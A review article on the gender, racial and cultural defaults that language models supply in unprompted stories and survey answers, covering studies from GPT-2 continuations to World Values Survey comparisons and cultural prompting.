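# Cultural and demographic defaults in unprompted language model generations

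## What a default is and how it shows in generated text

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has to invent details to answer even a short request. If the prompt is "write a story about a doctor", the doctor needs a name, and most names hint at a gender and a language. English soon calls for "he", "she" or "they". The hospital has to be in some country. The doctor may go home to a husband, aging parents or an empty flat, and a character may pray. The prompt specifies none of these details. A default is what a model supplies about identity or culture when the prompt leaves it open. A prompt is open if it names no value for the attribute under study, so it can be open for some attributes and not others. For example, "write a story about a doctor in Lagos" fixes the city but leaves gender and religion to the model.

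A default is a pattern across many outputs, so a single output can't show it. One story about a woman doctor in Ohio could come from a model that writes women half the time or from one that only writes women. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Should Be Generated?* that an invented character has no true identity to get wrong, so no single generation is a mistake, but the distribution over repeated generations can be lopsided. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), two scholars of digital narrative, came to much the same view by reading generated stories. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, they had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories with no nationality in the prompt and 50 for each of 236 countries. Any one of the stories seemed to be about a particular person in a particular place, but they no longer gave that impression when read together.

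Judging whether a measured default is bad requires a distribution to compare the outputs with, and the choice of distribution matters. When Zheng and colleagues asked six models for an American CEO, 77% to 100% of the characters were women, compared with 33% of actual chief executives and 50% under an even split.

### Identity left open, demanded or specified

Studies of "bias in generated characters" often differ in whether their prompts leave identity open or require the model to choose one. Zheng and colleagues used both kinds of prompt, with six models, twelve countries, six occupations and 30 generations for every combination. Half of their prompts asked only for a story or a character sketch about, say, a nurse in Brazil. The other half also required the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, with no hint of which values to pick. An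 identity given in response to the second kind of prompt is an elicited identity.

The two kinds of prompt give different information. With open prompts, every model stated gender in all 30 outputs of the typical combination, and stated race, religion and sexual orientation in none of them. The typical figure for orientation was zero even though a woman's mention of her husband could count as evidence. When the prompt required all four attributes, the typical combination produced usable answers in 80% to 100% of outputs, depending on the model and the attribute. Nearly all of the study's findings about religion therefore come from prompts that required one, because the models mostly did not mention religion otherwise.

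Requiring a model to state an attribute can also change which one it chooses. In a separate experiment with nurses, engineers and CEOs in four countries, 79% of the characters from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash were women when the prompt left gender open, and 48% when it required a gender. The share for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max rose from 57% to 79%, though the researchers reached that model through two different services and could not fully separate the effect of the service from that of the prompt. The other four models shifted by less than 12 percentage points. Religion was even more sensitive to the prompt. In all six models, the mix of faiths changed depending on whether the prompt required religion alone or along with the other three attributes. Zheng and colleagues therefore never pool open and elicited results, and they warn against reading the elicited ones as defaults.

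A prompt can also specify the identity outright. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, used instructions such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 2,700 self-descriptions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, spread evenly over fifteen combinations of race and gender. Because the researchers set how often each identity appeared, this design can show how a model portrays Asian women but not how often it would write about them unasked.

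### Silence rates and shares

Two numbers describe the default for an attribute. The silence rate is the share of generations that give no usable evidence about it. The other number is the share of each value among the outputs that do give evidence. If *u* of *n* outputs are silent and *a* outputs state a given value, then

silence rate = *u* / *n*, and share = *a* / (*n* − *u*).

Suppose a researcher sends "write a story about a doctor" 30 times and gets 24 stories about women, 3 about men and 3 that don't specify the doctor's gender. The silence rate is 3/30, or 10%. The female share is 24/27, or 89%. Dividing by 30 would give 80%, but that treats the three silent stories as though none of them could be about a woman. The choice of denominator matters little with so few silent stories. Chance is a bigger problem, because with 27 usable stories a standard 95% interval for the female share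 runs from about 72% to 96%. Thirty generations are enough to establish that this model leans heavily toward women, but far too few to distinguish it from a model whose true share is 80%.

If 27 of the 30 stories don't indicate gender and the other three are about women, the female share is 100%, but that figure means almost nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore score a combination only if at least 20 of its 30 outputs give usable evidence. They also note that their main score uses only shares, so two models with the same shares would score the same even if one gave usable evidence far more often.

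The share of stories a study counts as silent on an attribute depends on what it accepts as evidence. The software that coded these stories had to quote the exact words that established an attribute. For gender, a pronoun or a word like "mother" was enough. For race and religion, the text had to state the identity, and the software could not infer it from a name, a dish, a garment or a neighborhood. Under that rule, a story about a surgeon named Fatima who fasts through Ramadan counts as silent on religion, although almost any reader would infer that she is Muslim. A study that guesses religion from names would count far fewer of the same stories as silent, but it would make more mistakes. Silence rates from different studies can be compared only when the studies use the same coding rules.

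### Markedness

The linguistic concept of markedness helps interpret these omissions. In many pairs of words, one is plain and general, or unmarked, while the other is marked by an extra sign. For example, "lion" can refer to an animal of either sex, while "lioness" refers only to a female. Roman Jakobson and Nikolai Trubetzkoy developed the distinction for sounds and grammar in the 1930s, and later writers, including Linda Waugh in 1982, applied it to social categories. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of this work, American texts usually mention race when a person is not white and omit it when the person is white, the assumed case.

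Readers may therefore infer a character's race even when a story never mentions it and a coder records none. This does not justify coding every character of unstated race as white. Readers take different things for granted in a story set in Ohio than in one set in Nigeria, and Cheng and colleagues note that the unmarked group varies with context. A story may also leave out race because it is short. The open story prompts that Zheng and colleagues used, for example, allowed no more than 120 words.

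When a prompt specifies an identity, markedness appears in the vocabulary. Cheng and colleagues searched for words significantly more common in descriptions of a marked group than in those of white people and of men. GPT-4 described a white man with pale skin that reddened if he forgot his sunscreen, and an Asian woman with almond-shaped eyes that seemed to hold the stories of her ancestry. Even after the researchers removed pronouns and every explicit mention of race or gender, a simple classifier assigned GPT-4's descriptions to the right group about 96% of the time.

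One limit of the method is that Cheng and colleagues chose "white" and "man" as the unmarked groups based on earlier research on web text, rather than by counting what models write when the prompt leaves race and gender open. A model can also treat a group as marked even when most of its characters belong to that group. In the experiment with nurses, engineers and CEOs, women were the majority of characters in all six models when the prompt didn't specify gender.

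### Training and sampling

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages, and a default could enter at any of them. They begin with a base model, which learns only to continue text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) well across an enormous quantity of writing. Rettberg and Wigers stress that the result is a model of texts, with whatever skew the texts have. English Wikipedia, for instance, has more biographies of men than men's careers would justify, and its biographies of women say more about family. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers that people or other models have written. In preference training, human raters or another model then compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Raters who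 reward warm, inoffensive stories could shift the typical hero a long way, even if no one involved had an opinion about where a doctor in a story should come from. To find out which stage was responsible for a default, researchers need to compare counts from the finished chatbot with counts from the base model and the intermediate versions.

At each step in writing, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likelier tokens. At temperature *T* the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that at some point in the doctor story the model gives "she" 80% and "he" 20% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes 94 to 6, and at temperature 2 it becomes 67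 to 33. As the temperature approaches zero the software picks "she" every time, and the output no longer shows that "he" had a 20% chance at temperature 1. Cheng and colleagues set the temperature to 1 to get more varied descriptions. A study of the same model at a temperature near zero would find less variety.

Some evidence suggests that such tendencies are more than sampling noise. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of how readily models infer a user's demographics from the wording of a question, found that response rates were stable across temperatures and repeated runs. But the response rate measures only how often a model guesses, so the split between "male" and "female" guesses could still vary.

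### Values surveys and WEIRD societies

Culture is harder to measure than gender, which can be counted from pronouns, and much of the work on it borrows measures from social science. The most common source is the World Values Survey, which has questioned representative national samples about family, religion, trust and politics since 1981. According to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*, its waves have reached over 120 countries with almost 90% of the world's population. From a selection of the answers, the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel compute two scores for each country and plot them as a cultural map. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mostly reflects how important religion is. The other runs from survival to self-expression values, which the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains as the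 freedom of individuals to plan their lives apart from obligations to kin. The map is convenient for research on language models because anyone can put the same questions to a model and plot its answers among the countries. However, it loses much detail by reducing a whole population to one point. The survey's own account of the map is also not neutral, since it describes the movement of countries toward the secular, self-expressive corner as an "emancipatory moral progression".

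The other yardstick is WEIRD, short for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) applied the term to the societies that supply most of psychology's research subjects. In leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, 96% of subjects came from countries with 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States. Henrich and colleagues argued that these subjects are often outliers. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers of the Kalahari saw no difference between equal lines. Critics replied that WEIRD researchers had also designed the experiments and had picked ones that gave striking results at home, which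 might explain some of the apparent extremity. Henrich and colleagues also caution against treating their comparisons as points along a single scale. From 2023 on, researchers gave GPT models some of the same surveys and tests to see which populations the models' answers resembled.

A model's survey answers may not match the stories it writes. A survey question states its topic and offers a fixed set of replies. Asked how important family is in life, a chatbot may give the balanced answer that its training rewards, then write story after story in which a daughter gives up her career to come home. Fiction draws on habits of plot and genre that questionnaires don't measure. A story can also leave a topic out, which multiple-choice questions are designed to prevent.

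Free-text and survey tasks are also measured differently. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), a study of models told to take on a demographic identity, uses both. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios freely, while for opinion-poll questions the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each permitted answer. They had to leave Middle Eastern and nonbinary identities out of the poll task because the polling data did not cover them. Studying what a model supplies unasked requires looking at its free text. Survey answers are indirect evidence, and how well they predict the stories a model writes needs to be tested each time.

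## 2019 to 2023: first counts in stories by GPT-2 and GPT-3

Researchers began analyzing large amounts of free text in 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2. The findings from this period are about models that developers have long since replaced. GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 (2020) were base models, so researchers could not rely on them to follow a request like "write a story about a doctor". Instead, they typed the opening of a text and the model continued it.

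### Word associations

Earlier studies often measured bias in single words. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar uses have similar lists. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used those similarities to imitate the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of how readily people pair two ideas. With embeddings trained on web text, they reproduced many human associations, including a preference for flowers over insects and links between gender and careers. Embeddings also produce analogies, and *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) listed gendered ones, such as "she" is to "he" as "nurse" is to "surgeon".

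An association between "nurse" and "she" in word embeddings doesn't show how many nurses in a model's stories are women. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) reports that embedding scores don't reliably predict how a finished program will treat different groups. Embedding tests also depend heavily on which words the researcher starts from, which was one reason later researchers preferred to study text that a model wrote.

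### Jobs in sentence continuations

For *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), Sheng, Chang and colleagues wrote five sentence openings about work, such as "XYZ worked as", and five about reputation, such as "XYZ was known for". They replaced XYZ with "the woman", "the man", or a Black, White, gay or straight person. The smallest version of GPT-2 wrote 500 continuations per group for each kind of opening.

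Ordinary sentiment software was unreliable at scoring these texts. Two popular programs gave a neutral rating to a sentence about someone working as a pimp for 15 years. Sheng and colleagues therefore defined "regard", which measures how a sentence makes the group look, whatever its overall tone. People's ratings of sentiment and regard correlated at 0.95 for sentences about reputation but only 0.70 for those about work. The researchers trained a classifier on 212 rated sentences and used it to score the rest. It was right about 79% of the time on a test set of 30 sentences, so small differences in its scores mean little.

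With openings about work, the classifier found more negative continuations for women than for men, and "prostitute" came up often. With openings about reputation, men fared worse than women. Black people and gay people fared worse than White people and straight people with both kinds of opening. Because every prompt named the group, these results don't show which groups the model writes about by default.

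OpenAI left gender open in a test for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. For 388 occupations, the researchers entered an opening such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of male words ("man", "male") and female words coming next. Male words were likelier for 83% of the occupations. The researchers also computed an average over all *n* occupations:

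score = (1/*n*) Σ log [*P*(female) / *P*(male)].

The average was −1.11. If the logarithm is natural, male words were typically about three times as likely as female ones. Changing the opening to "The competent detective was a" moved the average to −2.14, which makes male words more than eight times as likely, while "incompetent" left it close to −1.11. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports −0.77 for another large model on a similar test.

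These scores compare two sets of words and ignore all other continuations, so they don't give a silence rate. In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) did measure how often gender appeared, by having several models continue about 10,000 openings of Wikipedia sentences about professions, such as "A flight nurse is a registered". Only 6.57% of the texts, including the Wikipedia originals, were classified as male or female. Among those, the ratio of male to female texts across four fields averaged 3.18 for GPT-2 and 2.29 for Wikipedia. Science and technology, where GPT-2's ratio was nearly eight to one, raises both averages. Pooling the texts from all four fields gives about 2.2 for GPT-2 and 1.4 for Wikipedia. GPT-2's ratio is higher than Wikipedia's either way, but BERT, an older Google model, had a lower average ratio than Wikipedia.

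Whether GPT-2 exaggerated real inequality also depended on the measure. In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) collected 396,000 continuations of openings such as "The woman works as a". Eight jobs made up half of the results for women, compared with sixteen for men. The five most common jobs for women, led by waitress and nurse, made up 41% of women's results, whereas the top five jobs in US labor data account for 17% of working women.

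GPT-2 divided individual jobs between men and women more evenly than the US labor market does. It overstated women's share by an average of 8.7 percentage points in jobs where they are under a quarter of the workforce, and understated it by 6.5 points in jobs where they are over three-quarters. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may write more about exceptions, such as male nurses, than about the usual case.

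### GPT-3 stories that begin with a sentence from a novel

Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, studied much longer texts. They drew their prompts from 402 contemporary novels in English, including bestsellers, Pulitzer Prize winners and fiction from around the English-speaking world. They used software to identify 2,154 main characters and, for each, randomly chose ten sentences that named the character but contained no "he" or "she". GPT-3 continued each sentence five times at a temperature of 0.9, producing more than 100,000 stories. They compared these stories with the passages that followed the same sentences in the novels.

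Lucy and Bamman inferred gender from pronouns where they could. Software matched pronouns to names, and a character counted as feminine if at least 75% of the matched pronouns were forms of "she", or masculine if at least 75% were forms of "he". Of 734,560 characters, 48.3% had no pronouns. For these, the researchers looked for a title such as "Mrs." If there was none, they checked US birth records from 1990 to 2019 and assigned a gender if at least 90% of the babies with that name had it. They acknowledge that American records don't always suit names from other countries, and their collection includes global fiction.

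On average, both GPT-3's stories and the novels had more masculine characters than feminine ones. The gap was slightly smaller when the main character was feminine. Lucy and Bamman charted these averages without stating percentages. For main characters, the result is only partly a default, because a prompt about someone named John already suggests a gender. The supporting characters are better evidence of a default, because GPT-3 mostly had to invent them.

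When a character's name was ambiguous, GPT-3 sometimes used "he" in one continuation of a prompt and "she" in another. Lucy and Bamman paired 7,334 such stories to see what changed when the prompt stayed the same. They identified topics with a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. Across all the stories, family took up 1.4 percentage points more of the text when the main character was feminine, and politics took up 0.8 points more when the character was masculine. In the paired stories, the differences shrank to 0.7 and 0.3 points. Much of the original gap therefore came from the prompts, but some of it was associated with the gender GPT-3 gave the character.

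The researchers went back to word embeddings to measure how the stories described people. They collected the adjectives and verbs attached to each main character and measured how close these were to lists of words about appearance, intellect and power. Feminine characters scored higher on appearance and lower on power than masculine ones, both in the novels and in the paired stories. They usually scored higher on intellect too, but the difference was not significant in the paired stories. Intellect scores rose when the prompt had the character doing something intellectual. Powerful verbs in the prompt had much less effect on power scores, and even with such a verb, characters who weren't masculine scored lower on average than masculine characters. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) later found the same differences in appearance and power in stories by GPT-3.5 and by human writers on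 Reddit.

### Nationality in GPT-2 text

Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, prompted GPT-2 with "The … people are", filling in the adjective for each of 193 countries. The model wrote 100 texts of up to 500 words for each nationality and another 100 that began "The people are", for a total of 19,400. The program VADER scored their sentiment from −1 to +1, mainly by looking up words in a list. France had the highest score, 0.375, and South Sudan the lowest, −0.728. Common adjectives in the texts about South Sudanese people included "dead", "desperate" and "poor".

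South Sudan was at war for much of the 2010s, so grim text about it isn't necessarily biased. Venkit and colleagues therefore also scored 50 English-language news articles from or about each country. The South Sudanese articles averaged 0.169, 0.897 above GPT-2's score, while the French articles were only 0.126 above. British articles were less positive than GPT-2's text about the British. This suggests GPT-2 made poor and war-torn countries sound worse than the press did. However, the articles included local news, which may be more positive about a country than the foreign coverage GPT-2 was trained on.

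The study's best-known result, that sentiment rises with a country's number of internet users, is less secure. Average sentiment was 0.495 for the countries with the most users and 0.176 for those with the fewest. But the highest single country scored 0.375, so no group should average 0.495, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. It also reports correlations of 0.818 with internet users and 0.935 with economic status. Correlating the group averages with the order of the groups gives almost exactly these figures, so they probably rest on four or five data points rather than 193 countries.

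Adding "hopeful" or "hardworking" before the nationality raised the score of the group with the fewest internet users to 0.400 and removed the significant differences between groups. This is a modest success, since a flattering adjective would probably make a text about anyone more positive.

### Personas for marked and unmarked groups

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could follow instructions, which allowed Cheng and colleagues to request a description of a person directly. Their *Marked Personas* method has five steps:

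1. The researchers choose the groups to study and declare one race and one gender unmarked, in this case "white" and "man".
2. The model describes a member of every group in response to the same prompts. Six wordings with 15 samples each gave 90 personas per group from each model.
3. For each word, the researchers compare its odds of appearing in the marked group's personas with its odds in the unmarked group's.
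4. They divide the difference in log odds by its standard error to get a *z*-score, and keep the words that score above 1.96.
5. For a group marked by both race and gender, such as Asian women, they keep only the words that pass against white people and also against men.

Suppose "petite" appears 40 times in 10,000 words about Asian women and 5 times in 10,000 words about white people. The difference in log odds is about 2.1 and its standard error about 0.47, so *z* is 4.4 and the word passes. If the counts were 4 and 1, *z* would be only 1.2. The full calculation also uses word frequencies from the other personas to keep rare words from producing extreme scores. Some words will still pass by chance in a text with thousands of different words, but two other statistical methods picked out many of the same ones.

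The method finds each group's distinctive words in the generated text instead of starting from a list of stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues had tried such a list and found that GPT-3.5 used more "Black" stereotype words for white people than for Black people, because the words it used were compliments like "tall" and "athletic". GPT-4's distinctive words for white people were mostly about coloring, such as "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". Its distinctive words for several other groups included "culture", "heritage" or "proud", and those for Middle Eastern people also included "religious". "Resilience" was especially common in descriptions of Black women.

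Cheng and colleagues found the same contrast in stories, generating 30 for each combination of race and gender. Apart from words that identified the group, the only words distinctive of the unmarked groups were neutral ones like "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian characters featured martial arts, and those about women of color often stressed determination and hard work. One story introduced its white hero, Jack, as "an ordinary man". In another example, an older version of GPT-3.5 described a white man from the United States with an office job, a wife and two kids.

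The models could therefore describe a white man without making his identity the subject, though the prompts never left race or gender open.

### The belief in a male and Western skew

These studies encouraged the belief that language models reproduce the male and Western skew of their training data. The evidence for a male skew was fairly direct, since GPT-3 favored male words after most occupations and put more men than women in its stories, much as novelists do. The evidence for a Western skew was weaker. GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked from Reddit, and about half of Reddit's traffic came from the United States, but none of these studies counted where GPT-2 or GPT-3 set a story when the prompt named no country. Female characters became much more common in later models' stories, which complicates the belief. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) had already reported this change in GPT-4.

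## 2023 to 2024: comparing model answers with WEIRD populations

From 2023, stronger evidence of a Western lean came from questionnaires rather than stories. Researchers at the time often compared language models with "humans" in general. OpenAI's GPT-4 report described human-level performance on professional and academic tests, and some social scientists proposed using models in place of human research subjects. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) objected that values and habits of thought differ so much between societies that such comparisons need to name the society. Co-author Joseph Henrich had helped introduce the term WEIRD. The team set out to find which populations GPT's answers most resembled.

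### GPT and 65 nations

The human answers came from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which ran from mid-2017 to early 2022. After cleaning the data, Atari and colleagues had responses from 94,278 adults in 65 nations. They put the survey's questions to a model identified in the main text only as "GPT" and sampled 1,000 answers to each question, about as many as a national survey collects. They kept 262 variables for the analysis.

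Across all of these variables, GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by the group of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

The main test had two steps. The researchers first gave each nation *c* a similarity score:

*s*(*c*) = the correlation, across all survey variables, between the average answers of people in nation *c* and GPT's answers.

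A nation scores high if its people give high ratings where GPT does and low ratings where GPT does. Because this is a correlation, it ignores any constant gap. If a nation's averages were all one point above GPT's, its score would still be a perfect 1. The researchers then took *d*(*c*), each nation's cultural distance from the United States, and calculated

*r* = the correlation, across nations, between *s*(*c*) and *d*(*c*).

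Across the 49 nations with available data, GPT's resemblance to a population fell as the population's cultural distance from the United States increased (*r* = −.70). Distance accounted for about half of the variation in resemblance (0.70² = 0.49). A rank correlation gave almost the same result (−.72), and the relationship remained after the researchers allowed for similarities between neighboring countries.

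Some of this correlation was to be expected, because Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had also used World Values Survey answers to calculate the cultural distances they published in 2020. Since GPT's answers were closest to those of Americans, its similarity to other countries was likely to fall with their cultural distance from the United States. Measures of a country's development don't have this problem, and they predicted GPT's similarity to the country about as well or better. That similarity correlated at .85 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, .85 with the logarithm of income per person and .69 with the share of people online.

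GPT was unlike any of the human populations in some respects. Atari and colleagues used principal component analysis, which condenses many variables into a few components that capture the main differences between populations. GPT again fell near the WEIRD countries on the first two components, which covered 34.3% of the variation, but it was an outlier on the third and fourth. Saying that GPT answers like an American would overstate the result, because even the country nearest to an outlier can be far from it.

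The paper explains the lean as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", meaning that people in WEIRD societies write most of the text online and a model trained on that text picks up their attitudes. In 2023 this hypothesis was plausible but not directly tested, because the team did not compare models trained on different data.

### The triad task and the "I am" task

Atari and colleagues also wanted to test habits of thought, in addition to the opinions that surveys measure. In the triad task, a person sees three items and picks the two most closely related. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", someone might pair hair with beard because both are hair on the body. Psychologists call this grouping by category analytic thinking. Someone else might pair hair with shampoo because people use shampoo on hair, which is called holistic thinking. People in WEIRD societies pair items by category more often than people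 elsewhere.

The researchers gave GPT 20 such triads 1,100 times and compared its average with those of 31 human populations. GPT was about as analytic as people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The human samples were weaker than those in the survey, because all but one consisted of visitors to the website yourmorals.org, who may not be typical of their countries. The exception was the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of South America, whom researchers had interviewed individually.

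In the other task, people normally complete 10 or 20 sentences beginning "I am". People in WEIRD societies tend to mention personal characteristics, such as "I am athletic" or "I am hard-working". Elsewhere, people more often mention roles and relatives, as in "I am a mother of three" or "I am Joseph's brother". The researchers instead asked GPT to "List 10 specific ways that an average person may choose to identify themselves". Over 1,100 runs, GPT listed many personal characteristics and few relationships, much like WEIRD respondents.

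This result concerns how GPT describes an average person, not how it would describe itself. The human respondents were describing their own lives, so the comparison is between two different tasks. The wording may also have contributed to the result, because asking how people "choose to identify" themselves suggests that identity is an individual choice. But asking about an average person makes the task more useful for studying defaults, because it brings this test closer to an open prompt than any other in *Which Humans?*.

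### Five GPT models on the cultural map

Atari and colleagues had tested one model. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published version 2024) compared five that OpenAI released between May 2020 and May 2024: GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. It used only the ten survey questions from which Inglehart and Welzel compute their cultural map, such as whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, a bad thing or neither. The human answers came from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and covered 107 countries and territories.

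Each question followed the instruction "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". To reduce the influence of any one wording, the researchers tried ten versions, replacing "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person" and "world citizen", and averaged the results. They tested GPT-3 with only one version because OpenAI withdrew it before they could try the others. The researchers placed each model on the map and measured its straight-line distance from every country.

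GPT-4o was very close to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and Andorra (0.21), and farthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). GPT-3.5-turbo was nearest to Sweden, and GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands. GPT-4 was nearest to Australia, but at a distance of 0.86 it was not very close to any country. All five models were well toward the self-expression end of the horizontal axis, which is associated with tolerance of foreigners, gender equality and acceptance of gay people. They differed more on the axis from traditional to secular values, with no trend from older to newer models. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average on that axis, while GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular.

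Because the phrase "average human being" has an approximately correct interpretation, this result is easier to call an error than most defaults, such as the home country of an invented doctor. Most people live outside Europe and the English-speaking countries, so an answer typical of Finland is a poor estimate of the human average. The result is also narrow, since Tao and colleagues asked ten questions, all in English. They warn that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in ordinary use, and other researchers doubt that a questionnaire designed for people measures anything stable in a model.

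### Naming a country

Tao and colleagues then repeated the questions, telling the model that it was an average human being born and living in a particular country, a method they call cultural prompting. An earlier study had tried this with GPT-3 for five countries and found that the model still misrepresented local values. Tao and colleagues tested all five models on all 107 countries and territories. If the method works, a model's answers for Jordan should be closer to Jordanians' actual values than its default answers are.

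| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Reduction | Countries and territories brought closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% | 71.0% |

Naming the country helped in most cases, and it helped much more with the three newer models. The share of countries brought closer is a poor measure of how much it helped. GPT-3 improved for 80.4% of countries, a larger share than GPT-4o, but most of its improvements must have been small, because its average distance fell by only 12%. Even the lowest average distance, 1.57, is a substantial error, about as large as the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay.

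The averages also hide large differences between countries. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, nearly a perfect match. For Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland had similar increases, and Taiwan went from 2.40 to 3.94. Some losses were inevitable for countries that already matched the default, because they had little room to improve, but losses this large were not. GPT-4o's answers must have moved by at least 2.23 on the map when the prompt mentioned Finland, although hardly any movement was needed. One possible reason is that the model exaggerates the views it associates with Finns in contrast to other people, and so gives more extreme answers than most Finns would.

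In *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), Qi, Papyshev and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Instruct's answers to 47 questions on social values with those of 64 countries and territories. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option instead of sampling answers. They also found that naming a country brought the model's answers slightly closer to the human ones, but the match was still better for rich and Western countries. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, and later researchers tested whether cultural prompting also changes longer texts.

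### Which survey results later studies reproduced

The general Western lean has held up well across developers and ways of asking. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's Llama-3, Alibaba's Qwen, and BLOOM, whose training data included 46 languages. Their prompt gave the model no role and ended with words to the effect of "my answer would be". *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asked models to answer as a "typical person", and the answers fell in the Catholic European part of the cultural map.

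In June 2026 The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 recent models. According to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post with long excerpts from the article, most of the models were secular and self-expressive like the Western democracies, and generally more so than the countries themselves. xAI's Grok was an exception, high on self-expression but more traditional than nearly every country. A developer's home country did not reliably predict a model's position. Tunguz points out in *AI Worldviews* that Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen were close together, while two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far apart.

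These results also support the less famous finding in *Which Humans?*, that GPT was partly an outlier. A later Economist article, reposted as *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, reports that OpenAI's models gave more secular answers than respondents in any country. *Calibrated Value Personas* also found that a model's repeated answers varied much less than the answers of people in one country. A thousand answers from GPT can therefore have a similar average to the answers of a thousand Americans and still leave out most of the disagreement among those Americans.

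Studies have not agreed on which part of WEIRD matters most. Zhou and colleagues ranked countries by how closely their people's answers matched a model's, then compared that ranking with five others, one for each letter of the acronym: a standard classification of Western countries, average years of schooling, an index of industrial competitiveness, income per person and a rating of political rights. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. All 25 comparisons were positive. Democracy had the highest figures, from 0.30 for BLOOM and Qwen to 0.42 for GPT-3.5. Leaving ties aside, 0.42 means that in about 71% of pairs of countries, the more democratic country was more similar to GPT-3.5. The figures for income were only 0.15 to 0.18.

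Qi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When they entered all five measures into one regression, income was the strongest predictor of a good match with GPT-3.5 Instruct, being Western was a weaker one, and democracy was not significant. East Asian populations and Russia matched the model fairly well despite not being Western. The two teams asked different questions and calculated similarity differently, and only Qi and colleagues controlled for the overlap between the five measures. Rich countries also tend to be educated and democratic, and these influences are hard to separate with about 65 countries. The evidence supports a lean toward rich democracies as a group but does not show which of their features is responsible.

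### Evidence on training data

Later research has given some support to the "WEIRD in, WEIRD out" hypothesis. Qi and colleagues found no correlation between a country's number of internet users and how well the model matched it, which suggests that the amount of text is not all that matters. The share of the population online did not explain the bias toward Western and rich countries, but a rating of internet freedom, which covers censorship, obstacles to access and violations of users' rights, explained part of it. Perhaps people in countries with heavy censorship write plenty of text that doesn't reflect what they would tell a survey interviewer. A substantial part of the bias remained unexplained, and Qi and colleagues suggest that human feedback during training may have contributed.

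The Economist reported two results that fit this account. Hannah Waight and colleagues put politically charged questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language favored its government, compared with the answers in English. The Economist also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. According to the article, as quoted on Why Evolution Is True, Talkie's answers rated God as extremely important, expressed great pride in being a British citizen and put more weight on law and order than those of any of the current models. Talkie differs from those models in more than its training data, but this is still fairly direct evidence that the survey answers depend on the text a model is trained on.

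### Human rights and less WEIRD models

A Western lean in survey answers isn't always a fault. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, it chose "never justified", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan in the World Values Survey. Few users would want a model to answer somewhere between the two. The researchers therefore tested whether models with less WEIRD answers also gave more answers that conflict with human rights.

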